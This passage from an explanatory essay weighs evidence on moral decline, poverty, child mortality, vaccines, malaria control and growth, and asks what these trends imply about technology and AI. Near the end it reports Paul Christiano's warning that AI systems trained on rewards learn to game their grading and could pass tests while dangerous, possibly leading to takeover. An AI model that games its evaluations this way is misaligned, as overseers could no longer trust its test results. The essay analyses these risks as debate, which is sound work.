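Their explanation is that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that bad memories fade faster. Suppose a person notices 60 bad acts and 40 good ones every year, and 20 years later remembers half of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. Good acts make up 40% of what she sees today but 52% of what she remembers from 20 years ago (32 out of 62), so she will believe that people have got worse even though nothing has changed.

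This explanation predicts that the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, whose good deeds they hear about, and when they judge years before they were born, which they can't remember. Both predictions held up in small American samples. Participants thought that people in general had become less kind and honest since 2005 but that individuals they knew had improved. They also thought the general decline had begun at about the time they were born. On a seven-point scale, they rated people at 4.27 in 2021, 5.13 in the participant's birth year and 5.14 twenty years before that. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that these tests make their explanation plausible but don't establish it as the cause.

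*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* suggests that adults project their present traits onto the children they grew up with, so well-read adults think children used to read more. Narcissistic adults remember those children as narcissistic, and they are less likely than others to think that young people have become more narcissistic.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputes the claim that morality hasn't declined, in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*. Most of the surveys about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. The statistic that Mastroianni and Gilbert relied on, the share of variation in answers that the survey year explains, can also make a large change look negligible. The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. Alexander wasn't sure he had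 understood the statistic, but a rough calculation supports him. If the fall was steady and the surveys were evenly spaced, the share explained is

(0.15² ÷ 12) ÷ (0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.008

The fraction divides the variation between years by the variation between individual yes-or-no answers, which is always large. By the same arithmetic, the average of 0.3% that Mastroianni and Gilbert report for American surveys is compatible with shifts of nearly ten percentage points, so their evidence of stability is considerably weaker than it sounds.

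Alexander suggests that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. Someone who learned in 1940 that morality meant churchgoing and chastity has seen morality decline by that standard. This would also explain why people think the decline began when they were born. It explains people's answers about kindness and honesty less well, since most generations value both, unless people's idea of what counts as kind has changed too.

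All of this research is about how people treat each other. Similar biases could affect beliefs about poverty, but Mastroianni and Gilbert didn't test that, and few people in rich countries have memories of extreme poverty that could fade.

### Why are people more hopeful about their own lives?

Ipsos also asked in 2017 whether living conditions would get better over the next 15 years. For their own family, 48% of people said yes. The share fell to 39% for their country, 35% for people around the world and 29% for the world's poorest people. People tended to be less hopeful about groups they had less direct experience of, as one would expect if they relied on the news to learn about those groups. Sweden was an exception, with 39% expecting improvement worldwide and 31% in their own country.

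People can be far more satisfied with their own lives than with their country. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life* reports that in January 2026, 80% of American Democrats were satisfied with their personal life and 3% with the way things were going in the country. These answers needn't contradict each other, because a person with a good job and a happy family can still think the government is doing serious harm. Satisfaction with the country also depends heavily on which party holds the White House, so it is a poor measure of living standards.

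People may be too gloomy about their country or too hopeful about themselves, and the gap between the two beliefs doesn't show which is wrong. Personal hopes have also fallen in the United States. In 2025, only 59% of people there gave high ratings to the life they expected in five years, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking almost 20 years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). People elsewhere are often more hopeful. In a global end-of-year survey that Gallup Pakistan describes, 37% of people expected 2026 to be better than 2025 and 25% expected it to be worse, with the most hope in the Global South.

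### Does a bias make the pessimists wrong?

A bias can explain why people hold a belief, but the belief may still be true. If people report decline about equally often in good decades and bad ones, their reports today are almost no evidence either way. Determining whether things are getting worse requires other data.

Some of those data now support the pessimists. Extreme poverty has hardly changed since 2019, so "about the same" would be the right answer to a question about the past five years, and conflict deaths and autocracy have increased. But the pessimistic answers from 2017 were still wrong, because those questions covered 20 years and poverty was still falling quickly then.

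The same reasoning applies to optimists, some of whom have reasons to promote good news. The Gates Foundation, which paid for the 2017 survey, also funds health programmes of the kind that look successful when people know child mortality has fallen. Ipsos' *The Paradox of Progress* (2017), a summary of the survey, links weak support for aid to public ignorance of what aid achieves and calls this a "messaging problem for the development sector". These interests are a good reason to check which questions and years the sponsors chose, but child deaths have still fallen.

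Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, argues that publicising progress encourages people to act, because they give more readily to something that works. She accepts that talking only about progress risks complacency, and that people who can't afford a house compare themselves with their peers and parents rather than with someone born in 1850. In the 2017 Ipsos survey, the best-informed people were the most hopeful, while only 17% of those who got no questions right expected the world to become better off. Hopeful people may simply find good news easier to believe, and when Max Roser wrote about these results in 2018, he knew of no study that had tested whether learning the facts changes what people expect.

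## How much of the improvement is owed to technology?

People who agree that poverty and child deaths have fallen often disagree about why. Solar costs and internet use don't help answer the question, because both measure technology itself. In the United States, less smoking averted far more cancer deaths than better treatment did. The declines in child deaths and poverty are harder to explain, because new tools reached families at about the same time as higher incomes, more schooling and larger health budgets.

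### How can researchers tell what caused a trend?

Child mortality halved while the share of people online rose about twelvefold, but hardly anyone thinks the internet was the main reason. Even when an improvement closely follows the introduction of a technology, something else may have caused it. Zanzibar introduced free modern malaria drugs in late 2003 and free bed nets for young children and pregnant women in early 2006. *Impact of Artemisinin-Based Combination Therapy and Insecticide-Treated Nets on Malaria Burden* reports that in one district, young children's odds of infection were 45% lower in 2005 than in 2003, a fall that could be due to chance, and 97% lower in 2006. The timing is consistent with the nets having worked, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the weather.

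Randomised trials can measure the effect of a single technology. In several African countries, mostly in the 1990s, researchers randomly chose which communities got insecticide-treated nets first. Christian Lengeler's review of these trials found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17%. Such trials are about the strongest evidence of cause available, but researchers can't randomly assign economic growth to countries to measure its effect in the same way.

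When researchers can't run a trial, they may be able to study a staggered introduction instead. In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) used the new drugs, vaccines and insecticides that spread around the world from the 1940s. Countries that had lost many people to malaria stood to gain more from these advances than countries with little malaria. Life expectancy rose most in the countries that stood to gain most, which is good evidence that the new methods caused the increase. Income per person did not rise faster in those countries, partly because their populations grew.

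The third approach is to model what would have happened without the technology, as Goddard and colleagues did for American cancer deaths. The best-known figures for lives saved come from such models.

### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The points formed a curve that rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones. Pritchett and Viarengo (2010), in *Explaining the Cross-National Time Series Variation in Life Expectancy*, write it as

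ln(life expectancy) = a + b × ln(income per person)

and find that b is about 0.1. Doubling income therefore multiplies life expectancy by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, which takes a country from 55 years to 59.

Preston also found that the curve had moved upward over time, so people lived longer at any given income. Suppose a country doubles its income and its life expectancy rises from 55 to 67. If the extra income alone would have added four years, the other eight come from the upward shift. Preston estimated that income alone explained only about 15% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. The shift has been large. In 2000, China had roughly the income of the United States in the 1880s but the life expectancy of the United States in 1970, as Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) point out in *The Determinants of Mortality*.

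The shift is the part of the rise in life expectancy that income doesn't explain, so it may not be due to technology. *Mortality and development revisited* reports that the shift in poorer countries between 1940 and 1970 was still 8.8 years when Preston added literacy and nutrition to his model. Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede argue in *Education and Health* that schooling predicts life expectancy better than income does and leaves less of the rise unexplained.

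Cutler and colleagues doubt that income matters much. Countries that grew faster between 1960 and 2000 did not gain noticeably more years of life. Most of China's post-war fall in infant mortality came before its economy began growing quickly around 1980, and India's progress slowed after its reforms of the early 1990s. Pritchett and Viarengo reply that doubling income adds only about four or five years of life in a poor country, so an epidemic or a good vaccination campaign can easily hide the effect. In countries with more than 50 years of data, life expectancy rose with income about as the curve predicts. Their reply is a fair answer on timing, but it doesn't show that higher income caused the gains, because a capable government could raise both income and life expectancy.

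Economic growth doesn't guarantee longer lives. *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* finds that American states and counties kept getting richer between 2010 and 2019 while their life expectancy stagnated or fell (Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Several teams have tried to divide the fall in child mortality between its causes. Jamison, Murphy and Sandbu (2016), in *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?*, attribute about 80% of the fall in 95 low- and middle-income countries between 1970 and 2004 to "technical progress". Child mortality fell by an average of 3.4% a year, and they count as technical progress the trend of 2.7% a year that remained after allowing for income, women's schooling and the number of doctors. That trend includes how fast each country adopted known methods,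 along with anything else that improved steadily and isn't in the model.

Bishai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Contributing to Maternal and Child Mortality Reductions*, reach a seemingly opposite result to Jamison and colleagues, mostly because they label the causes differently. Across 768 versions of their model, they attribute an average of 89% of the fall between 1990 and 2010 to wider coverage of things like vaccination, clean water and schooling, and the rest to these becoming more effective. Growth in GDP per person accounts for about 20%. If a country vaccinates more children, Bishai and colleagues count the result as coverage, while Jamison and colleagues would count much of it as technical progress.

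In a third estimate, Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues attribute 51% of the fall between 1970 and 2009 to women's education, according to *Sharp drop in under-five mortality and associated factors in Burkina Faso*. The shares can't be added together. Suppose a vaccine saves 100 children, but only children whose mothers went to school get it. If either the vaccine or the schooling were missing, all 100 would die, so each can be credited with 100% of the lives saved, and the shares add up to 200%.

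### How many lives have vaccines saved?

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely quoted estimate, that vaccines against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccine accounts for 61% of the total. The paper also attributes 40% of the fall in global infant mortality to vaccination, with the share ranging from 21% in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific region to 52% in its African region.

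The team combined 22 models. For measles and polio, they simulated how infection spreads with and without vaccination, which captures the protection that unvaccinated children get when fewer people around them are infected. For tetanus and a few other diseases they used a simpler method, which amounts to

deaths without vaccination = actual deaths ÷ (1 − coverage × efficacy)

If 200 children die of a disease in a country where 80% are vaccinated and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, about 714 would have died without the vaccine (200 ÷ 0.28), so it averted 514 deaths. If its true efficacy is 80%, it averted only 356. Small errors can therefore change the result substantially when coverage is high, and the researchers took official coverage figures as given. They couldn't carry all the uncertainty through their models, so their estimate of 154 million deaths averted has no proper margin of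 error.

The estimate assumes that, without vaccination after 1974, the world would otherwise have developed much as it did. In that world, governments would probably have tried harder to prevent measles in other ways, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the eradication of smallpox and the vaccines against COVID-19 and HPV. The World Health Organization (WHO) paid for the study and, according to a report from its advisory committee, planned to use the results for advocacy. These are reasons to read the assumptions closely, though independent groups built many of the underlying models.

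*Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* estimates that vaccination averted 37 million deaths in 98 poorer countries between 2000 and 2019. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* estimates 50 million for the same years. The second study covers more countries and counts each averted death in the year of vaccination, so its total includes deaths that would have occurred after 2019, such as a death from liver cancer in 2060 prevented by vaccinating a baby in 2015.

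Neither figure measures how much vaccines contributed to the improvement since 2000, because many children were already vaccinated by then. First-dose measles coverage rose from about 72% in 2000 to 86% in 2019. If the vaccine is 90% effective and measles would kill 100 children a year without it, that rise in coverage would cut deaths from 35 to 23. Vaccination would avert 77 deaths in 2019, 12 more than in 2000. Shattock and colleagues likewise find that vaccines contributed most to the decline in infant mortality in the 1980s, and that other measures have saved a growing share of lives since.

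The same vaccine can also prevent many more deaths in one place than in another. Cutler and colleagues report that measles was directly killing fewer than 1,000 people a year in the United States by the time the vaccine arrived.

### Malaria control in Africa

*The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa* (Bhatt, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) estimates that bed nets, indoor insecticide spraying and modern drugs averted 663 million malaria cases between 2000 and 2015, with a 95% range of 542 to 753 million. Nets account for 68% of these, drugs for 22% and spraying for 10%. Over those years, the share of young children carrying the parasite fell from 33% to 16%.

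Few African countries had usable records of malaria cases, so the team started from blood tests in 27,573 places and data on net use from more than a million households. They modelled how infection changed as coverage rose, allowing for climate, wealth and how common malaria had been at the start. They then set coverage to zero and used the model to estimate how common infection would have been. They used separate models to convert infections into cases of illness, and most of the uncertainty comes from that step.

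This evidence is observational, so if places that received many nets also improved in ways the model misses, such as better housing, the estimated effect of nets includes the effect of those improvements. The trials make it very unlikely that this error explains the whole effect. Nets also came earlier and reached more people than drugs did, and the drugs are mainly meant to prevent deaths, which the study didn't estimate, so the 68% doesn't mean that nets work better. *The economics of malaria control in an age of declining aid* cites a fall of 57% in African malaria death rates over the period.

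### Growth, distribution and poverty

Vaccines don't explain why people can afford more. A common first step in explaining a fall in poverty is a method that the economists Gaurav Datt and Martin Ravallion published in 1992:

change in poverty = growth effect + distribution effect + residual

The growth effect is the change that would have happened if everyone's income had risen at the same rate. The distribution effect is the change that would have happened if average income had stayed the same and only people's shares of total income had changed. In this example, five people live in a country with a poverty line of $3.00 a day.

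| Person | Start | End | Growth only | Distribution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | $1.80 | $2.25 | $1.20 |
| B | $2.20 | $2.70 | $3.30 | $1.80 |
| C | $2.60 | $3.50 | $3.90 | $2.33 |
| D | $3.70 | $5.00 | $5.55 | $3.33 |
| E | $10.00 | $17.00 | $15.00 | $11.33 |
| Average | $4.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Poverty rate | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Poverty fell by 20 percentage points. The growth effect is −40 points and the distribution effect is zero, which leaves a residual of +20 points. The residual comes from person B, who would have escaped poverty if growth had been equal but stayed poor because inequality rose. The distribution effect does not count her because, at the old average income, she was poor with or without the rise in inequality.

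A World Bank textbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, removes the residual by applying the changes one after the other. Applying growth first gives a growth effect of −40 and a redistribution effect of +20. Applying redistribution first halves the growth effect to −20 and reduces the redistribution effect to zero. Some economists average the two results. Both calculations are arithmetic rather than causal findings, since they don't show where the growth came from.

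### What drove growth in China and India?

China's rapid progress against poverty began on farms. From 1978 the government let families farm their own plots and sell what they produced above a quota. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated that this reform caused about half of the growth in crop output up to 1984, and greater use of fertiliser about a third. China had bought large fertiliser plants from abroad in the early 1970s, so some of the technology was available before farmers had much incentive to use it fully.

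Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found that between 1981 and 2001, growth in farming reduced Chinese poverty three to four times as much as similar growth in industry or services. They estimated that China would have had fewer than a quarter as many poor people in 2001 if incomes within rural areas had not become more unequal. These results rely on the kind of price data the World Bank uses, which critics dispute for China before 2000.

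Trade and migration mattered more after that. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which removed the risk of a sudden rise in American tariffs. Bilge Erten and Jessica Leight found that exports and income per person grew faster, and workers moved out of farming, in the Chinese counties where that risk had been greater. Nearly 300 million people from rural China now work outside farming, many in distant cities.

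Datt, Ravallion and Rinku Murgai found that poverty in India fell faster after the market reforms of 1991, and that urban growth began to help the rural poor much more than before. Yet Petia Topalova found that poverty fell more slowly in rural districts whose industries lost the most tariff protection. Trade may have helped the country as a whole, but workers rarely moved to new places or industries, so the harm was concentrated in some districts.

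Technology played a part in almost all of these changes, from the machines in export factories to the seeds in the fields. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated its effect in farming by comparing countries that got better seeds at different times. Plant breeders produced high-yielding wheat and rice in the 1960s but took much longer with crops such as cassava, so when a country benefited depended on what it already grew. The researchers estimate that if these seeds had arrived ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. The slower breeding of other crops may help explain why Africa, which grows relatively little wheat and rice, gained later.

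### Inventing a remedy and delivering it

Many of the tools that have saved children since 2000 were already old.

| Remedy | When researchers had it | How far it had spread later |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 1923–27 | Under 5% of the world's infants in 1974, 86% in 2019 |
| Oral rehydration, a mix of sugar, salts and water for diarrhoea | Late 1960s | Still fewer than half of children with diarrhoea |
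| Insecticide-treated bed nets | Trials by the mid-1990s | Under 2% of young African children in 2000, about two-thirds in 2015 |

The ingredients for oral rehydration cost a few cents, so cost wasn't the main obstacle to its use. In 1971 Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor in a camp for refugees from the war in Bangladesh, ran short of intravenous fluid and gave cholera patients an oral rehydration drink instead. The death rate among them fell from about 30% to under 4%. Yet Cutler and colleagues report that diarrhoea still killed 1.8 million people in 2002, and that over a million more died of diseases that standard childhood vaccines prevent. They describe clinics where a third or more of the staff were absent, and governments that spent too little to run a health service.

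Countries that brought health technologies into wide use usually did so with money and organisation. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent workers to some 12 million homes to teach mothers to mix oral rehydration solution. International funding for malaria control rose about twentyfold in the 15 years when bed nets spread. Even small charges can keep people away, as Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found in a randomised trial at Kenyan clinics. The share of pregnant women who took a net was 60 percentage points lower when it cost 60 US cents than when it was free.

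But some of the obstacles to delivery were technical. Early bed nets had to be dipped in insecticide again every six to twelve months, and many families didn't do it. Manufacturers then made nets that stay effective for years. Freeze-dried vaccines made it easier to vaccinate people in villages without reliable refrigeration.

### Is technology the deepest cause?

The case for technology is that wealth and good government could not have saved most of these children without it. Pritchett and Viarengo give the example of Calvin Coolidge, who was US president in 1924 when his 16-year-old son died of an infected blister. Antibiotics could probably have saved the boy, but they were not yet available at any price. Cutler and colleagues also see knowledge and technology as the key to the long decline in mortality, and treat higher incomes largely as another result of new ideas.

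The case for institutions starts with the differences between countries. The same vaccines and drugs existed for everyone, yet in Jamison and colleagues' data, eight countries cut child mortality by less than 0.5% a year between 1970 and 2000, while 11 cut it by more than 4.3%. Technology available everywhere can't by itself explain that gap. Cutler and colleagues agree, and attribute the differences in health between rich and poor countries to governments' ability and willingness to use what is known.

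The two explanations are compatible because technology better explains why child deaths fell so much in the past century and not earlier, while institutions better explain which countries gained first. Most of the main tools against child deaths existed before 2000, so the fall since then probably owes more to delivering existing tools than to inventing new ones. Important exceptions include the newer malaria drugs and the vaccines against pneumonia and rotavirus.

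New tools can also improve the delivery of public programmes. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, officials introduced biometric payment cards for a public works programme in randomly chosen areas first. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that the earnings of participating households rose by 14%, mostly because private employers had to pay more. The cards would have been useless without the programme, which exists because India's parliament gave rural households a legal right to work in 2005.

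HIV treatment shows how much political pressure can matter once a remedy exists. Effective drug combinations reached rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. Activists campaigned for cheaper versions, an Indian manufacturer offered them for $350 a year in 2001, and foreign governments began paying for them on a large scale. More than 30 million people now take them. In South Africa, then president Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and the government held back treatment until courts and protesters forced a change. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues compared South Africa's programme with what neighbouring Botswana and Namibia had achieved with the same drugs, and estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

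## What can these trends show about technology's effects on society?

Many people cite falling poverty and child mortality as evidence about technology in general. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Human welfare has risen.
2. Technology helped to cause the rise.
3. Earlier warnings that technology would bring ruin were wrong.
4. New technology will therefore probably help too.

Some pessimists reason in the opposite direction, from the visible harm technology has done to the conclusion that it is harmful on balance.

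### Testing the optimists' argument

At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Pinker (2025) reviewed 14 measures of human welfare. Ten of them, including life expectancy, literacy and extreme poverty, were at their best level ever. The other four had slipped back to earlier levels: women's rights to about 2010, hunger in the poorest regions to about 2005, democracy to about 2000 and peace to about 1990. None had lost all its earlier gains. This supports the claim that welfare has risen, at least on these measures. But the list leaves out climate and wildlife, and the decline of democracy looks much larger when countries are weighted by population.

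Technology helped cause these gains, but that doesn't show that new technologies will generally benefit society. Vaccines and bed nets saved children because people designed them to save lives and then paid to deliver them. Their success is a good reason to expect a lot from a new malaria vaccine, but a weaker reason to expect good from a technology that people will also use for fraud and war. The fall in cancer death rates is partly evidence of technology's harms, because much of it came from less smoking, and the mass-produced cigarette was a new technology in the late 19th century.

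Pinker told the same audience that the gains came from knowledge and from institutions such as science and philanthropy. He doesn't think progress happens by itself, and said there is "no reason to expect things to go well at all". If he is right, a new technology's effects will depend on whether those institutions still work, and he said he was anxious about that.

The record of failed warnings is harder to interpret than it seems. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker gives as examples mass starvation, the exhaustion of natural resources and the Y2K bug, a fault that many experts expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. The book (Pinker, 2018) adds nuclear terrorism, which experts had predicted for forty years. Y2K is his strongest example. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but he reports that many countries and small firms did nothing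 and had no trouble either. This rough comparison suggests that the alarm was exaggerated.

Other predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. It would be a mistake to count this warning as a false alarm just because the disaster never came. Past predictions also can't include a correct one of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

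Pinker argues more convincingly that false alarms also do harm. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion. These cases are a reason to demand good evidence for a warning, but they don't show that any particular warning is false.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence about rare disasters

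In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that technology's effect so far has been "overwhelmingly positive". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Atomic bombs, for example, need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any angry person could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

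A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If the risk is r each year, the probability of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 26 years without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 10% |
| 1% | 77% | 63% |

Suppose someone in 2000 thought a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 1% equally likely. After 26 quiet years, the probability she should give to the lower risk is

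0.974 ÷ (0.974 + 0.770) ≈ 56%

These trends reveal little about whether technology has created a risk of rare catastrophe. Suppose someone in 2000 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher one. After 25 years without a catastrophe, she should be only about 56% sure of the lower figure. She would need about 325 such years to be 95% sure, and even that assumes a constant risk, which technology developed since 2000 may have changed.

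The difference between a 0.1% and a 1% yearly risk of a devastating event matters even compared with the best of the five trends. About 5.2 million fewer young children died in 2024 than in 2000. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. A 0.1% yearly risk of that means about 1.2 million expected deaths a year, and a 1% risk means about 12 million. Expected deaths would equal the fall in child deaths at a risk of about 0.4% a year, which is between the two risks we can barely tell apart from a record with no such event.

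The weakness of that comparison is that it groups all technologies together, when a society can adopt one without another. People could have had the measles vaccine without nuclear weapons, for example. For most decisions, it makes more sense to weigh the benefits and risks that a single technology adds.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of its potential, in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, which would leave a 95% chance of no catastrophe in 26 years. Pinker objects that such numbers reflect only the assessor's confidence, because nobody can rerun history and count how often a catastrophe occurs. That is fair, but the objection also applies to confident claims that the risk is tiny.

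Pinker also argues that technology makes this a uniquely safe era, since only a technological society could deflect an asteroid. He mentions that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million a year. If technology eliminated that risk but added a new one of one in 100,000 a year, extinction would be ten times as likely as before. His argument is much stronger for smaller disasters, such as famines and epidemics, which used to kill far more people.

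Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn image makes disaster look inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing. Inventions can also make earlier ones less dangerous, as a vaccine would for an engineered virus. Bostrom's general remedy, far more policing and global government, could do great harm in the wrong hands.

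### From visible harms to net harm

Technology has contributed to carbon emissions and overdoses, and there is evidence that early Facebook harmed students' mental health. To show net harm, pessimists would also have to count technology's benefits and subtract whatever would have happened anyway.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, was involved in most American overdose deaths in recent years. It is also a standard painkiller in surgery. The death toll is a good measure of the harm, but it can't show whether the world would be better off if chemists had never made the drug. That is also not the most useful question, since a government can try to stop illegal sales while keeping fentanyl available to hospitals.

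Benefits are also harder to see than harms. Suppose driverless cars have 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. People can film the 20 crashes, but they can't identify who would have been hurt in the 80 that were avoided.

The pessimists' case is stronger when a technology's harm is delayed. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants. For more than 40 years, statistics on living standards would have shown the benefits of refrigeration but none of the damage to the ozone layer.

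### What past progress shows is possible

Max Roser's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (Our World in Data, 2018) draws the more modest conclusion that the world is awful, but much better than it was, and can be much better still. In 2021, 5.9 million children died before the age of 15, or 4.4% of all children. Until the 19th century, about half did. The rate in the European Union is 0.47%, and if every country matched it, over five million fewer children would die each year.

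Roser bases his claim about the future on what some places have already achieved, so it doesn't depend on the trend continuing. Ritchie similarly cites Bangladesh, which cut deaths among babies faster than India did despite being poorer. Such comparisons are good evidence of what known remedies can achieve, but they can't be extended to a technology without a track record. They are also compatible with worries about catastrophe.

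### Who gains, and who decides?

Some critics accept that technology raises average welfare but object to how the gains are shared. In the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill writes that Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century. Both countries could have gained, since the ratio would have risen from 4 to 10 if India's income had doubled while Britain's grew fivefold. An average of the two would then show the growth but not the widening gap. Steam power wasn't the only cause of that gap, because Britain ruled India for much of the period.

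Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant approach to artificial intelligence (AI), which aims to build autonomous systems that outperform people, tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. Falling poverty does not rebut this argument, because people can become richer while losing their say over how they live. Rebutting it would take evidence such as who owns the systems and whether the people they affect can refuse them.

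### How people use the trends in debates about AI

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the trends most directly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines what could go right once AI systems are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He expects these systems to achieve 50–100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

One of his examples is cancer. Amodei writes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so humanity is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. With AI, he thinks deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. The American death rate has actually fallen by about 1.5% a year since 2000. If it kept falling at that pace from 2023 to 2100, it would drop by about 69%, but a 95% fall would take

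ln(20) ÷ 0.015 ≈ 200 years

Better laboratories also can't repeat the decline in smoking, and the fall in death rates hasn't reached poorer countries.

Amodei also calls a doubling of the human lifespan, to 150 years, "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. If half of all children died at the age of one and everyone else lived to 70, life expectancy would be about 35. If every child survived, it would double to 70 without any adult living longer. Another doubling would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges that this needs different methods, so the earlier doubling is little evidence that they will work.

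His main argument doesn't rely on these trends. He thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that brilliant researchers could make them much sooner. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realized it could be used to edit genes. Cancer statistics can't show whether AI would make such discoveries sooner.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on what people and governments will accept. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Oral rehydration is cheap and simple but spread slowly, which suggests his guess is optimistic. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. He later wrote a second essay, about AI's dangers, which Zvi reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

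The World Bank instead bases its case for AI on the recent slowdown in development. Gill writes that development progress is at a 75-year low and that nothing else in prospect offers as much potential benefit as AI. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. The slowdown shows that poor countries need something new, but it doesn't show that AI will meet that need.

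The Bank's evidence on how fast AI spreads is mixed. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, however, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries. Yet by April 2025, 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. Far fewer people in low-income countries are online, so across the whole population, people in high-income countries were at least 100 times as likely to use it.

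Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They criticise AI executives who predict a compressed century for ignoring such bottlenecks. They also criticise people who point to a bottleneck, such as slow clinical trials, without asking how to make trials faster. The first criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses slow experiments, missing data and human institutions at length. He expects AI to find ways around many of them, so his disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is mainly about how long that will take.

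The five series offer some evidence on that dispute. Internet use spread quickly, largely because people bought their own phones, whereas bed nets spread only with a large rise in international funding. An AI adviser on a phone may therefore spread much faster than an AI-designed drug that needs a working clinic.

The trends barely help us judge warnings of catastrophe. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Pinker had compared fears of AI to the Y2K bug, partly because he thought nobody would give a system great power without testing it first. Christiano's concern directly challenges that reasoning, since a system that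 games its tests can pass them and still be dangerous.

Child mortality has no bearing on which of them is right. Even three years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence. If a "high" risk means 30%, the world would still have a 70% chance of getting through those years safely, compared with 99% if the risk were 1%. The behaviour of AI systems, in tests and in use, is much better evidence. Gill advises developing countries to leave such worries to rich countries. That may be a sensible division of effort, but an AI takeover would affect developing countries too.

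Much of this disagreement depends on what AI resembles. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares it with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. If that view is right, the record of earlier technologies is a reasonable guide to AI's effects, but because that record covers only tools, it would be a poor guide to AI systems that came to pursue goals of their own.

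| Disagreement | What the five series contribute |
|---|---|
| Can living standards improve greatly within a generation? | Strong evidence that they can |
| How fast do useful technologies reach poor people? | Some evidence, mainly from internet use and child deaths |
| Did technology cause the gains? | Little without trials or careful comparisons |
| Will the gains from AI be widely shared? | Little, because averages hide who gains |
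| Who should control AI? | Nothing |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | Almost nothing |

### Five tests for a claim about technology

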